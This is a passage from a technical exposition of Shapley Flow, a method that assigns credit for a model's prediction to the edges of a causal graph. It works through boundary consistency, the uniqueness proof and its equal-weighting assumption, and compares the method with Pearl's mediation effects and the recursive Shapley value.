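| $d, b, a, c$ | 1 | no |
| $d, c, a, b$ | 1 | no |
| $d, b, c, a$ | 0 | yes |
| $d, c, b, a$ | 0 | yes |

Wang and colleagues give only the signs of the credits. If all eight histories have equal weight, $a$ gets ¼, $b$ and $c$ get −⅛ each, and $d$ gets 0.

If $A$ is on the model side, a message along $d$ updates $A$ and $Y$ in a single step, so the message along $a$ cannot arrive between the two updates. The payoff stays at 0, and $a$ gets 0 instead of ¼.

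Although this game's payoff depends on the order of the messages, an ordinary function gives the same credits. Let the values sent along $a$ and $d$ change from 0 to 1, and let $A$ copy the value from $d$. Let $Y$ be 1 only if the value from $a$ is 1 and the values from $b$ and $c$ differ. Averaging over the eight histories again gives ¼ to $a$ and −⅛ each to $b$ and $c$. If $A$ is on the model side, the values from $b$ and $c$ always change together, so $Y$ stays at 0 and $a$ gets no credit.

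Wang and colleagues solve the problem by averaging only over histories that are possible at every boundary. Let $HE(h)$ be the set of fully detailed histories that a history $h$ could stand for, given that any message entering the model side takes full effect before the next event on the data side. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of all boundaries, $h$ is boundary consistent if we can choose a history $h_{\mathcal{B}}$ for each boundary such that

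$$\Bigl(\bigcap_{\mathcal{B} \in \mathcal{M}} HE(h_{\mathcal{B}})\Bigr) \cap HE(h) \neq \emptyset$$

At least one detailed history must fit the view from every boundary. In the example, this requirement leaves the four depth-first histories, in which $b$ and $c$ come directly after $d$. Edge $a$ gets 0 in all four, so the two boundaries agree.

The restriction also discards some information. In the version with the ordinary function, $a$ gets no credit, even though $Y$ would depend on $a$ if $b$ alone failed to pass on its new value.

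Boundary consistency also works in only one direction, because adding detail upstream can change the credit of downstream edges. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of three inputs is 1, and a single source feeds all three directly. When all three change from 0 to 1, each input's edge to the output gets ⅓. If we insert a node between the source and the first two inputs, depth-first histories update those two consecutively, so the third input's edge gets ½ and the other two edges get ¼ each.

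## Averaging over depth-first orderings

In a depth-first ordering, each message's effect reaches the output before the next message is sent, which keeps an edge's credit the same at every boundary. Shapley Flow runs the graph through many such orderings, records how much the output changes each time a message reaches it, and averages these changes.

The output can change only when a message arrives at the sink, and each arrival completes one path from the source. The method therefore assigns credit to paths first, then gives each edge the total credit of the paths that use it.

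### One run through the graph

The algorithm needs a single starting point. If a graph has several sources, as it usually does once we have added noise nodes, we add one more node with an edge to each of them. A message along one of these new edges switches an original source from its background value to its foreground value. One run then goes as follows:

1. Set every node to its background value, and let every edge carry the background value of the node it leaves.
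2. Switch the starting node to its foreground value and put its outgoing edges in some order.
3. Send the node's current value along the first edge in the order. Recompute the node at the other end from the latest values on all its incoming edges.
4. Put that node's outgoing edges in some order and repeat step 3 from there, until a message reaches the sink.
5. Credit the change in the sink's value to every edge on the path just followed.
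6. Go back along the path to the last node that still has edges left in its order, and continue with the next one. Stop when no node on the path has any left.

For the exact result, we repeat this for every possible choice of orders and average the credits.

The sprinkler example has one source, the season, so it needs no extra node. The run below starts from the winter day, with rain at 4, the sprinkler at 0, wetness at 4 and a prediction of 4. The season sends its message to the sprinkler first, and the sprinkler sends its message to wetness first.

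| Path | Values along the way | Prediction | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season, sprinkler, wetness, prediction | Sprinkler 6, wetness 10 | 4 to 10 | 6 |
| Season, sprinkler, prediction | Sprinkler 6 | 10 to 16 | 6 |
| Season, rain, wetness, prediction | Rain 1, wetness 7 | 16 to 13 | −3 |

The edge from wetness to prediction belongs to the first and third paths, so its credit is 6 − 3 = 3. The edge from season to sprinkler belongs to the first two paths, and its credit is 12. Both numbers match what we found earlier by switching off single edges. The path credits also show that the 3 points on the edge from wetness to prediction combine a gain of 6 from the sprinkler with a loss of 3 from the drier weather.

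Three paths have six possible orders, but only four are depth-first. In the other two, the path through the rain comes between the two paths through the sprinkler.

### The two formulas

Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{dfs}}$ be the set of all depth-first orderings of the paths, and let $\pi(i)$ be the position of path $i$ in the ordering $\pi$. The function $\tilde\nu$ takes a list of paths and returns the output after the graph has processed them in that order. Wang and colleagues define the credit of path $i$ as

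$$\tilde\phi_\nu(i) = \frac{1}{|\Pi_{\mathrm{dfs}}|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi_{\mathrm{dfs}}} \Bigl(\tilde\nu\bigl([j : \pi(j) \le \pi(i)]\bigr) - \tilde\nu\bigl([j : \pi(j) < \pi(i)]\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The first term is the output just after path $i$ and the second is the output just before it. This is Shapley's average of marginal contributions with paths as the players, restricted to depth-first orders. The credit of an edge $e$ is the sum over the paths that contain it:

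$$\phi_\nu(e) = \sum_{p \,\ni\, e} \tilde\phi_\nu(p)$$

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, describe the same procedure as removing paths one by one in a depth-first order. Removing paths in the reverse of the order we added them produces the same differences, so the two descriptions agree. Janzing and colleagues also call Shapley Flow "a quite complex concept". Most of the complexity is in the bookkeeping, since each step only sends one value and recomputes one node.

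### Two paths that need each other

Averaging has no effect in a linear example like the sprinkler, because every ordering gives the same credits. A nonlinear example has a source $X_1$ that changes from 0 to 1, an intermediate node $X_2 = X_1$ and an output $Y = X_1 X_2$. The output also changes from 0 to 1. One path runs directly from $X_1$ to $Y$ and the other passes through $X_2$.

If the direct path comes first, $Y$ receives the new value of $X_1$ while the edge from $X_2$ still carries 0. The product stays at 0, so the direct path gets no credit. The message through $X_2$ then raises the product to 1 and gets all the credit. If the path through $X_2$ comes first, $Y$ receives a 1 from $X_2$ while its direct edge still carries 0. The product then stays at 0 until the message along the direct path arrives, so the direct path gets all the credit.

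| Ordering | Direct path | Path through $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path first | 0 | 1 |
| Path through $X_2$ first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each of the three edges lies on exactly one path, so each gets ½. The graph has two boundaries. When only $X_1$ is on the data side, the cut contains the two edges that leave $X_1$. When $X_2$ is also on that side, the cut contains the two edges that enter $Y$. The credits of the cut edges add up to 1 in both cases.

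### Natural direct and indirect effects

Causal inference already had a way to separate a direct influence from one that passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined two quantities for this purpose. Let $Z(x)$ be the value the mediator takes when the cause is $x$, and let $Y(x, z)$ be the outcome when the cause is $x$ and the mediator is $z$. With $x'$ as the background value, the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) are

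$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x', Z(x')), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = Y(x', Z(x)) - Y(x', Z(x'))$$

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change when the cause stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed.

In the product example, the direct effect is $1 \cdot 0 - 0 = 0$ and the indirect effect is $0 \cdot 1 - 0 = 0$, although the output changes by 1. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, use this example to argue that the two effects can leave the whole change unexplained. They attribute this to computing each effect from only one counterfactual, in which the other channel is inactive. Pearl's path-specific effects, which extend the idea to larger graphs by activating only a chosen set of paths,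 are also 0 for each path here.

The sum can also be too large. If we replace the product with an OR, so that $Y$ is 1 when at least one of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 1, each natural effect is 1 and their sum is 2. Shapley Flow again gives each path ½, because whichever path comes first produces the whole change in $Y$.

We could force the natural effects to add up to the total effect by giving one path its natural effect and the other path whatever remains. In the product example, starting with the direct path gives it 0 and the indirect path 1, while starting with the indirect path gives it 0 and the direct path 1. Singal and Michailidis consider this ad hoc because the result depends on which path comes first, so they average over the possible orders instead.

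In a graph with one mediator, we can write the Shapley Flow credit of the direct path in Pearl's terms:

$$\tilde\phi(\text{direct}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x', Z(x'))\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[Y(x, Z(x)) - Y(x', Z(x))\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the natural direct effect. The second is the effect of the direct edge when the mediator already has its foreground value, which is the negative of the natural direct effect of changing the cause back from $x$ to $x'$. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of undoing it. In linear models, undoing a change has an equal and opposite effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total and match the Shapley Flow credits.

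The two zeros are still correct answers to the questions Pearl had in mind. In one of his examples, a treatment causes headaches, the patient takes aspirin only for those headaches, and the treatment works only together with aspirin. If the manufacturer removed the side effect, the patient would stop taking aspirin and the treatment would stop working, as the natural direct effect of 0 predicts. A credit of ½ would mislead the manufacturer, because it divides up a recovery that has already happened, and the manufacturer wants to know what would happen if one of the two paths no longer operated.

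### Nodes reached by several paths

In the run through the sprinkler graph, the wetness changed twice, first to 10 and then to 7, and each change sent a message along the edge from wetness to the prediction. The run therefore took seven messages for six edges.

Edges that have not yet carried the newest value keep the previous one, which need not be the background value. For example, suppose two sources $u$ and $v$ both change from 0 to 1 and feed a node $A = u + v$. Two edges, $b$ and $c$, lead from $A$ to the output, which multiplies the two values it receives and so rises from 0 to 4.

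| Message to $A$ | Value of $A$ | Edge used next | Values on $b$ and $c$ | Output | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $u$ | 1 | $b$ | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From $u$ | 1 | $c$ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From $v$ | 2 | $b$ | 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| From $v$ | 2 | $c$ | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the third row, edge $c$ carries 1, a value that $A$ has in neither the background run nor the foreground run. Eight of the 24 orders of the four paths are depth-first, and averaging over them gives each path a credit of 1. Every edge between the two sources and the output lies on two paths, so it gets a credit of 2.

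The order of $b$ and $c$ may differ between the two visits to $A$, but the averages are the same if we use one order for both. Once a node has sent its value along all its edges and the messages have taken effect, the values downstream no longer depend on the order of the messages. A path's contribution depends only on which edges came earlier at each node along it, and it visits each node once. For the same reason, every node has its foreground value when the run ends. Wang and colleagues prove this by working through the nodes from causes to effects.

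### Flat graphs, sources and trees

On some graphs, Shapley Flow gives the same results as older rules. On a flat graph, for example, the credits are the SHAP values. Each path passes through exactly one feature, so every order of the features is depth-first and the path formula becomes the ordinary Shapley formula.

A depth-first run carries all the effects of one source to the output before starting on the next, so each source gets credit for everything that follows from it. Wang and colleagues state that the credits on a source's outgoing edges add up to its asymmetric Shapley value, provided the graph includes all the dependencies among the features.

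With several sources, this also depends on how we weight the orders. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent causes, $C$ is a copy of $A$, and the model computes $A \cdot B$. Both causes change from 0 to 1, and nearly all cases in the data have both at 0. Shapley Flow uses the two orders of $A$ and $B$ equally often and gives each cause ½. The usual asymmetric values give equal weight to the three orders in which $A$ comes before $C$, which are $(A, B, C)$, $(A, C, B)$, and $(B, A, C)$. Whichever of $A$ and $B$ comes later gets all the credit. $B$ comes after $A$ in two of the three orders, so $A$ gets ⅓ and $B$ gets ⅔. The two methods agree if we choose weights that make all orders of the sources equally likely, which the general definition of asymmetric values allows.

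Wang and colleagues found no public implementation of asymmetric Shapley values, so for their published comparisons they computed them from the Shapley Flow credits of each feature's noise node. The order makes no difference with linear models, but with non-linear ones their figures may differ from those the usual weights would give.

In the third case, the graph is a tree and the features belong to nested groups. Each edge into an individual feature then gets that feature's Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. In the Owen value, the groups arrive in a random order, and all members of one group arrive before the next group starts, just as a depth-first run finishes one branch before it begins another.

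Grouping can change the shares considerably. In Shapley's glove game, with its one left glove and two right gloves, the shares are as follows.

| Group | Owner of left glove | First owner of right glove | Second owner of right glove |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The two right gloves | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The left glove and the first right glove | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the last row, the second owner of a right glove gets nothing because the first right glove always arrives either before the left glove or directly after it.

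Analysts often add groups to a graph to make it easier to read. In their graph of medical data, Wang and colleagues added nodes for blood iron, blood protein, blood pressure and inflammation, each of which groups several laboratory measurements. With a non-linear model, such nodes can change how much of the credit each measurement gets.

### Sampling the orderings

A node with ten outgoing edges can order them in 3,628,800 ways, so an exact average is rarely possible. Wang and colleagues estimate it by the Monte Carlo method, drawing depth-first orderings at random and averaging the credits. Shuffling the outgoing edges at every visit to a node makes all depth-first orderings equally likely.

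Because every run ends with the foreground output, the credits in each cut add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ even after a single run. Sampling error affects only how that total is split among the edges. In the product example, the direct path's credit in each run is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The standard error of its average credit is 0.05 after 100 runs and 0.005 after the 10,000 that Wang and colleagues used.

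Sampling reduces the number of orderings, but each run still has to follow every path from source to sink. The number of paths can grow much faster than the number of edges. A chain of ten nodes followed by an output, with two edges at each of the ten steps, has 20 edges but 1,024 paths. In a transformer, the number of paths is the main obstacle to using the method directly.

When every function in the graph is linear, every ordering yields the same credits, so one is enough. This requires both the trained model and the functions that link the features to one another to be linear.

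Wang and colleagues used this case to check their method because the correct answers are known. They defined a feature's direct effect as its coefficient in the model times its change from background to foreground. They defined its indirect effect as the total change in output after an intervention on the feature, which includes the direct effect. They ran one test on the medical data and the other on random ten-node graphs, where each pair of nodes was connected with probability one half. The table gives the mean absolute error over 1,000 test cases.

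| Method | Direct, medical | Direct, random graph | Indirect, medical | Indirect, random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| On-manifold SHAP | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the definitions, since in a linear graph a path's credit is the change at its source times the product of the coefficients along it. The test confirms that the program works but doesn't measure how useful the credits are when a model is non-linear. The other methods were not designed to report both effects at once.

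### Several backgrounds

As with the ordinary Shapley value, linearity lets us handle several background inputs by averaging the credits computed against each one. We can include random draws of a discrete variable's noise in the same average.

Averaging the credits is different from averaging the background inputs and running the method once. In the product example, suppose $X_1$ is 1 in the foreground, 0 in one background and 1 in another. The first background gives each path ½ and the second gives each path 0, so the averages are ¼ each. They add up to ½, which is the foreground output of 1 minus the mean background output of ½. A single background with $X_1 = ½$ would have an output of ¼, so the output would change by ¾ and each path would get ⅜. That background may also be an input that never occurs, for instance if $X_1$ can only be 0 or 1.

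For most of their examples, Wang and colleagues used one background input for all methods, which makes differences between the methods easier to trace. They also explained one prediction against 100 backgrounds, for a woman of 51 with a systolic blood pressure of 118. The backgrounds had an average age of 50 and an average pressure of 135. On-manifold SHAP gave her age a credit of 0.23 towards the predicted risk, while independent SHAP gave it −0.07. The disagreement over the sign of age's credit, which had appeared for another patient with a single background, was therefore not just the result of an unusual reference person.

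An average over many inputs can also hide effects that cancel each other. Wang and colleagues averaged their income model's credits over 1,000 people and found that the direct and indirect effects of age had opposite signs, as did those of sex. A single score for each feature would have shown only their net effect.

### Pseudocode and public code

The pseudocode in the appendix to the Shapley Flow paper is meant to convey the main ideas, and copying it line by line gives wrong results. It evaluates the output using only the edges of the current path, whereas the path formula also includes all the paths earlier in the ordering. The pseudocode therefore compares each path with the background run while all other edges are inactive. This computes Pearl's path-specific effect, which is 0 for both paths in the product example.

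Wang and colleagues also published their code on GitHub, with tutorials. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists it as shapflow, version 0.0.1. The product example is a quick test for this package or any new implementation, because a correct program gives each of the example's three edges a credit of ½.

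## Flow conservation and the claim of uniqueness

Shapley justified his formula by proving that no other rule meets his conditions. Wang and colleagues make the same kind of argument for Shapley Flow. Their conditions, or axioms, apply to the game that each boundary $\mathcal{B}$ defines. The payoff $\nu_{\mathcal{B}}(S)$ is the output after the edges have delivered the messages in the list $S$, and $S + [e]$ is that list with a message along edge $e$ added at the end. Only boundary-consistent histories are permitted.

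- Efficiency: on every boundary, $\sum_{e \in cut(\mathcal{B})} \phi(e) = f(x) - f(x')$.
- Linearity: for payoff functions $u$ and $v$ and numbers $a$ and $b$, $\phi_{au+bv} = a\phi_u + b\phi_v$.
- Dummy edge: $\phi(e) = 0$ if $\nu_{\mathcal{B}}(S + [e]) = \nu_{\mathcal{B}}(S)$ whenever $S$ and $S + [e]$ are both beginnings of permitted histories.
- Boundary consistency: an edge in the cuts of two boundaries gets the same credit from both.

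Boundary consistency is new, and the other three adapt Shapley's conditions. His symmetry condition is missing from the list.

### Credit in equals credit out

Flow conservation follows from the axioms of efficiency and boundary consistency. For an intermediate node $c$, one valid boundary, $\mathcal{B}_1$, has all the sources and everything that $c$ depends on in the data side $D$, and $c$ and all other nodes on the model side. Moving $c$ to the data side gives a second valid boundary, $\mathcal{B}_2$.

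The two cuts differ only in the edges that touch $c$. The cut of $\mathcal{B}_1$ contains the edges into $c$, and the cut of $\mathcal{B}_2$ contains the edges out of $c$. Both also contain the set $R$ of edges that run from $D$ to the other nodes on the model side. Efficiency holds on both boundaries:

$$\sum_{e \text{ into } c} \phi(e) + \sum_{e \in R} \phi(e) = f(x) - f(x')$$

$$\sum_{e \text{ out of } c} \phi(e) + \sum_{e \in R} \phi(e) = f(x) - f(x')$$

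By boundary consistency, the sum over $R$ is the same in both lines. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

$$\sum_{e \text{ into } c} \phi(e) = \sum_{e \text{ out of } c} \phi(e)$$

In the sprinkler graph, credit of −3 from the rain and 6 from the sprinkler flows into wetness, and 3 flows out. Janzing and colleagues point out that if a node has a noise node, the edge from the noise node counts as an incoming edge. The credit leaving the node then equals the credit from its parents plus the credit from its own noise.

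Because each node passes its credit on, adding up the credits of all edges counts the same change repeatedly, just as adding up the node scores did. A path with three edges contributes its credit three times, so the sum over the whole graph is

$$\sum_{e} \phi(e) = \sum_{p} \ell(p)\,\tilde\phi(p)$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the number of edges in path $p$. For the sprinkler this is $3 \cdot 6 + 2 \cdot 6 + 3 \cdot (-3) = 21$. Inserting a node that merely copies the wetness before it reaches the prediction would raise the sum to 24 without changing anything about the model. Only sums over a cut have a fixed meaning, and Sun and colleagues describe Shapley Flow by this property, that the credits in every cut have the same sum.

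The credits only describe how one output changed, although the word "flow" suggests a substance moving through the graph. They can be negative, as on the edge from season to rain. Explaining a different output would change the credits, even though the messages along the edges would stay the same. Measuring wetness in different units would change the messages along its edges but not their credits.

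An edge can also get zero credit even though its message matters. Suppose a node $A$ copies a source that changes from 0 to 1 and sends the value along two edges, and the output is the first edge's value minus the second's. The two outgoing edges get credits of 1 and −1, so the edge into $A$ gets their sum, 0.

Conservation is also a weak test of a method. Any rule that assigns credit to paths and adds it up along the edges conserves flow, because every path that enters an intermediate node also leaves it. Giving each of the three paths in the sprinkler graph 3 points conserves flow and accounts for the full 9 points, but it credits the drier weather with making the pavement more slippery. An implementation that gives both paths in the product example a credit of 0 also conserves flow, but it accounts for none of the change. A useful check of an implementation therefore also compares the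 cut sums with $f(x) - f(x')$, although this still does not detect a wrong division of credit among the paths.

### The uniqueness proof

Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. They first show that at most one rule can do so.

The uniqueness argument begins by merging all the sources into one, which leaves the other boundaries unchanged. Since every edge belongs to at least one cut, it is enough to show that the axioms determine the credits on each boundary.

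On that boundary they build every possible payoff function out of very simple ones, called carrier games. The carrier game for an ordered list of messages $O$ pays 1 as soon as the messages so far start with exactly that list, and 0 otherwise:

$$v^O(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ starts with } O \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In such a game, the payoff can rise only when the last message in $O$ arrives. All other edges in the cut are dummies and get 0, so the last edge gets all the credit.

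Efficiency has to say how much that is. The usual total, $f(x) - f(x')$, does not apply, because a carrier game can end at 1 after some histories and at 0 after others. Wang and colleagues therefore use a more general form of the axiom. With $\tilde{\mathcal{H}}_{\mathcal{B}}$ for the set of permitted histories and $[\,]$ for the empty list, it reads

$$\sum_{e \in cut(\mathcal{B})} \phi(e) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{\mathcal{H}}_{\mathcal{B}}|} \sum_{h \in \tilde{\mathcal{H}}_{\mathcal{B}}} \nu_{\mathcal{B}}(h) - \nu_{\mathcal{B}}([\,])$$

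For an ordinary model, every permitted history ends at $f(x)$, and the formula reduces to the usual one. For a carrier game, the right-hand side is $q(O)$, the share of permitted histories that start with $O$.

Linearity then extends the result from carrier games to all games. Wang and colleagues prove that the carrier games are linearly independent, so there is only one way to write a given payoff function as a weighted sum of them. The weights are easy to find. If $O^-$ is the list $O$ without its last message, the weight of $v^O$ is $\nu(O) - \nu(O^-)$, the amount by which the last message changes the payoff. Adding up the shares gives

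$$\phi(e) = \sum_{O \text{ ending in } e} q(O)\,\bigl[\nu(O) - \nu(O^-)\bigr]$$

This is the average change in output when $e$ delivers a message, taken over the permitted histories.

The product example illustrates the steps. The source $X_1$ sends one message directly to the output, along edge $a$, and another to $X_2$, along edge $d$. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when both have arrived. The payoff is therefore the sum of two carrier games, one for the list $a, d$ and one for $d, a$. Each list makes up half of the permitted histories, so the game for $a, d$ gives ½ to $d$, and the game for $d, a$ gives ½ to $a$.

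The proof still has to show that Shapley Flow satisfies the axioms. The main step is to show that the boundary-consistent histories are exactly the depth-first ones, so the algorithm averages over the same set as the efficiency axiom. Wang and colleagues start from the boundary with only the source on the data side and move nodes to that side one at a time, each after all of its parents.

Every depth-first history is consistent because a node that receives a message sends its new value along all its outgoing edges before anything else happens on the data side. The whole sequence looks like a single update from a boundary further upstream.

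For the converse, suppose a consistent history is not depth-first. We move the node that crossed last back to the model side. Its outgoing messages must have taken full effect before the next event on the data side, and any order among them is depth-first, so the history at the smaller boundary must already fail to be depth-first. Repeating the argument leads back to the boundary with only the source on the data side. Every order of the source's messages is depth-first there, which is a contradiction.

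The argument that at most one rule exists uses only efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, applied to one boundary at a time. Boundary consistency matters because it determines which histories the other axioms refer to. If we averaged over all histories instead, the same argument would still produce exactly one candidate, but that candidate would give some edges different credits at different boundaries, as in the earlier four-edge example.

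### What the equal weights decide

The general form of efficiency gives every permitted history the same weight, and this equal weighting determines how the credit is divided.

Suppose we give the history $a, d$ in the product example a weight of ¾ and the history $d, a$ a weight of ¼. If we write these weights into the efficiency axiom, the proof still works and gives a unique rule, which credits $d$ with ¾ and $a$ with ¼. With all the weight on $a, d$, $d$ gets 1 and $a$ gets 0. We can choose any weights for the fully detailed depth-first histories and let every boundary inherit them, and the resulting rule is the only one that satisfies its own version of the axioms.

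These versions are equivalent for ordinary models, because each permitted history of a model ends at $f(x)$, so any weighted average of the final outputs is also $f(x)$. A rule that always sends the direct message first satisfies efficiency, linearity, the dummy axiom and boundary consistency for every model on the graph of the product example. The general form of efficiency excludes this rule only through its requirements for carrier games such as the one for $a, d$, and no model has such a payoff.

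Shapley's own proof uses sets where this one uses ordered lists. Its simplest games have value 1 once all members of a set have joined, and 0 before that. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) explains that the dummy condition and efficiency make the members of that set share a total of 1. These conditions don't determine how to divide the total, so Shapley needs symmetry to make the shares equal. An ordered list has a last member, so Shapley Flow leaves nothing to divide. It still has to choose how much weight to give each list, and it weights them equally.

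Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They write that their approach needs no symmetry axiom because using ordered histories already assumes symmetry. That is true of the averaging, but it does not give Shapley's symmetry condition for edges. The symmetry is among histories, and the graph's layout determines which histories are possible. In the earlier example with three interchangeable inputs, the two that shared an upstream node got less credit on their edges than the third.

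Without it, the rules for $n$ players that meet efficiency, linearity and the dummy condition form a space of $n2^{n-1} - 2^n + 1$ dimensions, according to *Symmetries of Quasi-Values* (2012). With three players, there are five free numbers, one for the split within each of the three pairs and two for the split among all three players. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives a theorem by Robert Weber that narrows the choice. If we also rule out negative shares in games where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth, the remaining rules are exactly those that average marginal contributions over orderings of the players, with any weights. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) identifies this family with asymmetric Shapley values.

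Weighting all orders equally gives the usual Shapley credits on a flat graph, but other weights give them too. With four players, we could average over only the 12 orders that an even number of swaps can produce from a starting order. Each player would join each possible coalition in the same share of orders as in the full set of 24, so the credits would be the same.

The equivalent assumption is easier to see in related theories. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) describes a Shapley value by Faigle and Kern for games in which some players must join before others. Ordinary symmetry is too weak to determine a unique rule for these games, so Faigle and Kern replace it with an explicit axiom about hierarchical strength, the fraction of permitted orders in which a player joins after all other members of a coalition. Under this axiom, a player who joins last twice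 as often as another gets twice the share.

The wording of the dummy axiom matters as well. Researchers had studied games that depend on order long before Shapley Flow, and *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) covers two ways to extend the Shapley value to them. Nowak and Radzik's value measures what a player adds when placed last. Sánchez and Bergantiños' value also considers what a player adds when inserted earlier. Suppose the payoff is 1 only if $a$ comes first and $b$ second. Nowak and Radzik's value gives 0 to $a$ and ½ to $b$. Sánchez and Bergantiños' value gives each ¼, because placing $a$ in front of $b$ also raises the payoff, so $a$ is not a dummy. Both reduce to the Shapley value when order doesn't matter. The dummy axiom in Shapley Flow follows the first approach, since it only considers adding an edge at the end of a list.

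Several different rules can each be unique under some set of natural axioms. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) extends the Shapley value to acyclic graphs whose nodes are coalitions, where linearity, efficiency, symmetry and the dummy condition do not determine a single rule. The paper keeps linearity and adds two axioms. One allows the removal of any coalition that achieves nothing beyond what its parts achieve, and the other divides credit in proportion to the number of edges when there are no intermediate nodes. These determine a unique rule, in which a player's share depends on the number of paths from the player to a coalition. The rule reproduces the original Shapley value on ordinary games, but it differs from rules based on hierarchical strength even in simple examples. It does not compete directly with Shapley Flow, because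 its graphs represent something different from a causal graph.

The uniqueness theorem is correct given its assumptions, and Shapley's theorem also depends on a symmetry assumption. But the uniqueness theorem gives no independent reason to weight the orders equally. Equal weights are a sensible default when nothing distinguishes the orders. Someone who knows that one message arrives before another has a reason to use different weights, much as Frye and colleagues did when they let causes join before effects. With those weights, the credits would still conserve flow and agree at every boundary.

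### Rewriting the model

Wang and colleagues also claim that Shapley Flow has implementation invariance, a term they take from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's work on neural networks. A rule with this property gives the same attributions to two programs that return the same output for every input, however differently they compute it. Wang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean that knowing the graph inside the model does not change the credit upstream of the model.

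To see why, we can take an edge from $u$ to $v$ and put the sources, $u$, and everything $u$ depends on in the data side, and all other nodes in the model side. The edge is then in the cut. Its credit depends on the model side only through the payoffs, so rewriting that side without changing the payoffs doesn't change the credit.

Shapley's theory contains a similar assumption. According to *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024), he made it an axiom that a player's value depends only on what each coalition is worth. If several users share the cost of a network, for example, only the cost of serving each group matters, not the engineering behind it. Shapley Flow makes this assumption only about the model side of a boundary. On the data side, the layout of the graph determines the permitted histories.

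Changes upstream can therefore alter an edge's credit even if the output remains the same function of the sources. The shared node above two of the three inputs had this effect, and splitting a node into parallel parts can too.

Even downstream, two programs that give the same output for every input can have different edge credits. Suppose a source that is either 0 or 1 has two edges to the output. One program multiplies the two values it receives, and another returns the first value and ignores the second. Both return the source's value in every normal run. When the source changes from 0 to 1, the edges get credits of ½ each in the first program, but 1 and 0 in the second. This is because the programs' outputs differ when only the first edge has delivered its new value, which can happen during a depth-first run but never in a normal one.

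Full implementation invariance holds only for the total credit of each source. If we add a starting node with one edge to every source, the new edges form a cut, and their credits depend only on how the output responds to the sources. We can therefore rewrite the computation after the sources without changing these credits, as long as the sources and the output's response to them stay the same.

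## The recursive Shapley value, a second rule that conserves flow

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021) introduced the recursive Shapley value (RSV) in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*. Like Shapley Flow, RSV gives credit to edges, conserves flow and has a proof of uniqueness. Singal and Michailidis later extended it to graphs with noise. The two rules agree on every linear graph, but on other graphs they can divide the same change differently.

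### Working down from the sources

RSV first divides the change in output among the sources, then moves down the graph and divides each node's credit among its outgoing edges. Singal and Michailidis introduce the idea with a linear example in which $X_1$ is the only source, $X_2 = 2X_1$, $X_3 = 3X_1$ and $Y = 5X_1 + X_2 + X_3$. When $X_1$ changes from 0 to 1, $Y$ rises from 0 to 10.

1. As the only source, $X_1$ gets all 10 points.
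2. For each edge that leaves $X_1$, we ask how much $X_1$ would have received if that edge had not passed on the change. Without the edge to $X_2$, the output would have risen by only 8, so this edge gets 2. By the same reasoning, the direct edge to $Y$ gets 5 and the edge to $X_3$ gets 3.
3. $X_2$ has received 2 points and has one outgoing edge, which therefore gets 2. The edge from $X_3$ to $Y$ gets 3.

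The geneticist Sewall Wright's 1918 method of path coefficients gives the same flows of 2, 5 and 3 by multiplying the coefficients along each path. In a non-linear graph, the loss from switching off an edge depends on which other edges are active, so RSV averages the loss over the possible sets of active edges, using Shapley's weights.

### The definition

Like Shapley Flow, RSV adds a starting node, numbered 0, with an edge to every source. An active edge passes on its sender's current value, and an inactive edge passes on the sender's background value. Let $O_j$ be the set of edges that leave node $j$, and let $S_j$ be the subset that is active. The function $y(S_0, \dots, S_n)$ gives the output for a choice of active edges, or the expected output if the graph contains noise.

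At the starting node, the players are the edges to the sources, and all other edges are active:

$$v_0(S_0) = y(S_0, O_1, \dots, O_n)$$

At any other node $j$, the players are the edges that leave it. A set of these edges is worth the credit that would have flowed into $j$ if only they had been active there:

$$v_j(S_j) = \sum_{i \to j} \pi_{ij}(O_0, \dots, S_j, \dots, O_n)$$

The credit $\pi_{jk}$ of the edge from $j$ to $k$ is its Shapley value in this game.

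The definition is recursive because $v_j(S_j)$ depends on the credits of the edges into $j$. To find $v_j(S_j)$, we solve the games of $j$'s parents again with only $S_j$ active at $j$, and those games depend in turn on the games of the parents' own parents. The recursion ends at the starting node, whose game depends only on the outputs $y$.

If no edge leaving $j$ is active, a change at $j$ cannot reach the output, so $v_j(\emptyset) = 0$. Shapley's efficiency condition then makes the credits of the outgoing edges sum to $v_j(O_j)$, which is the credit flowing into $j$.

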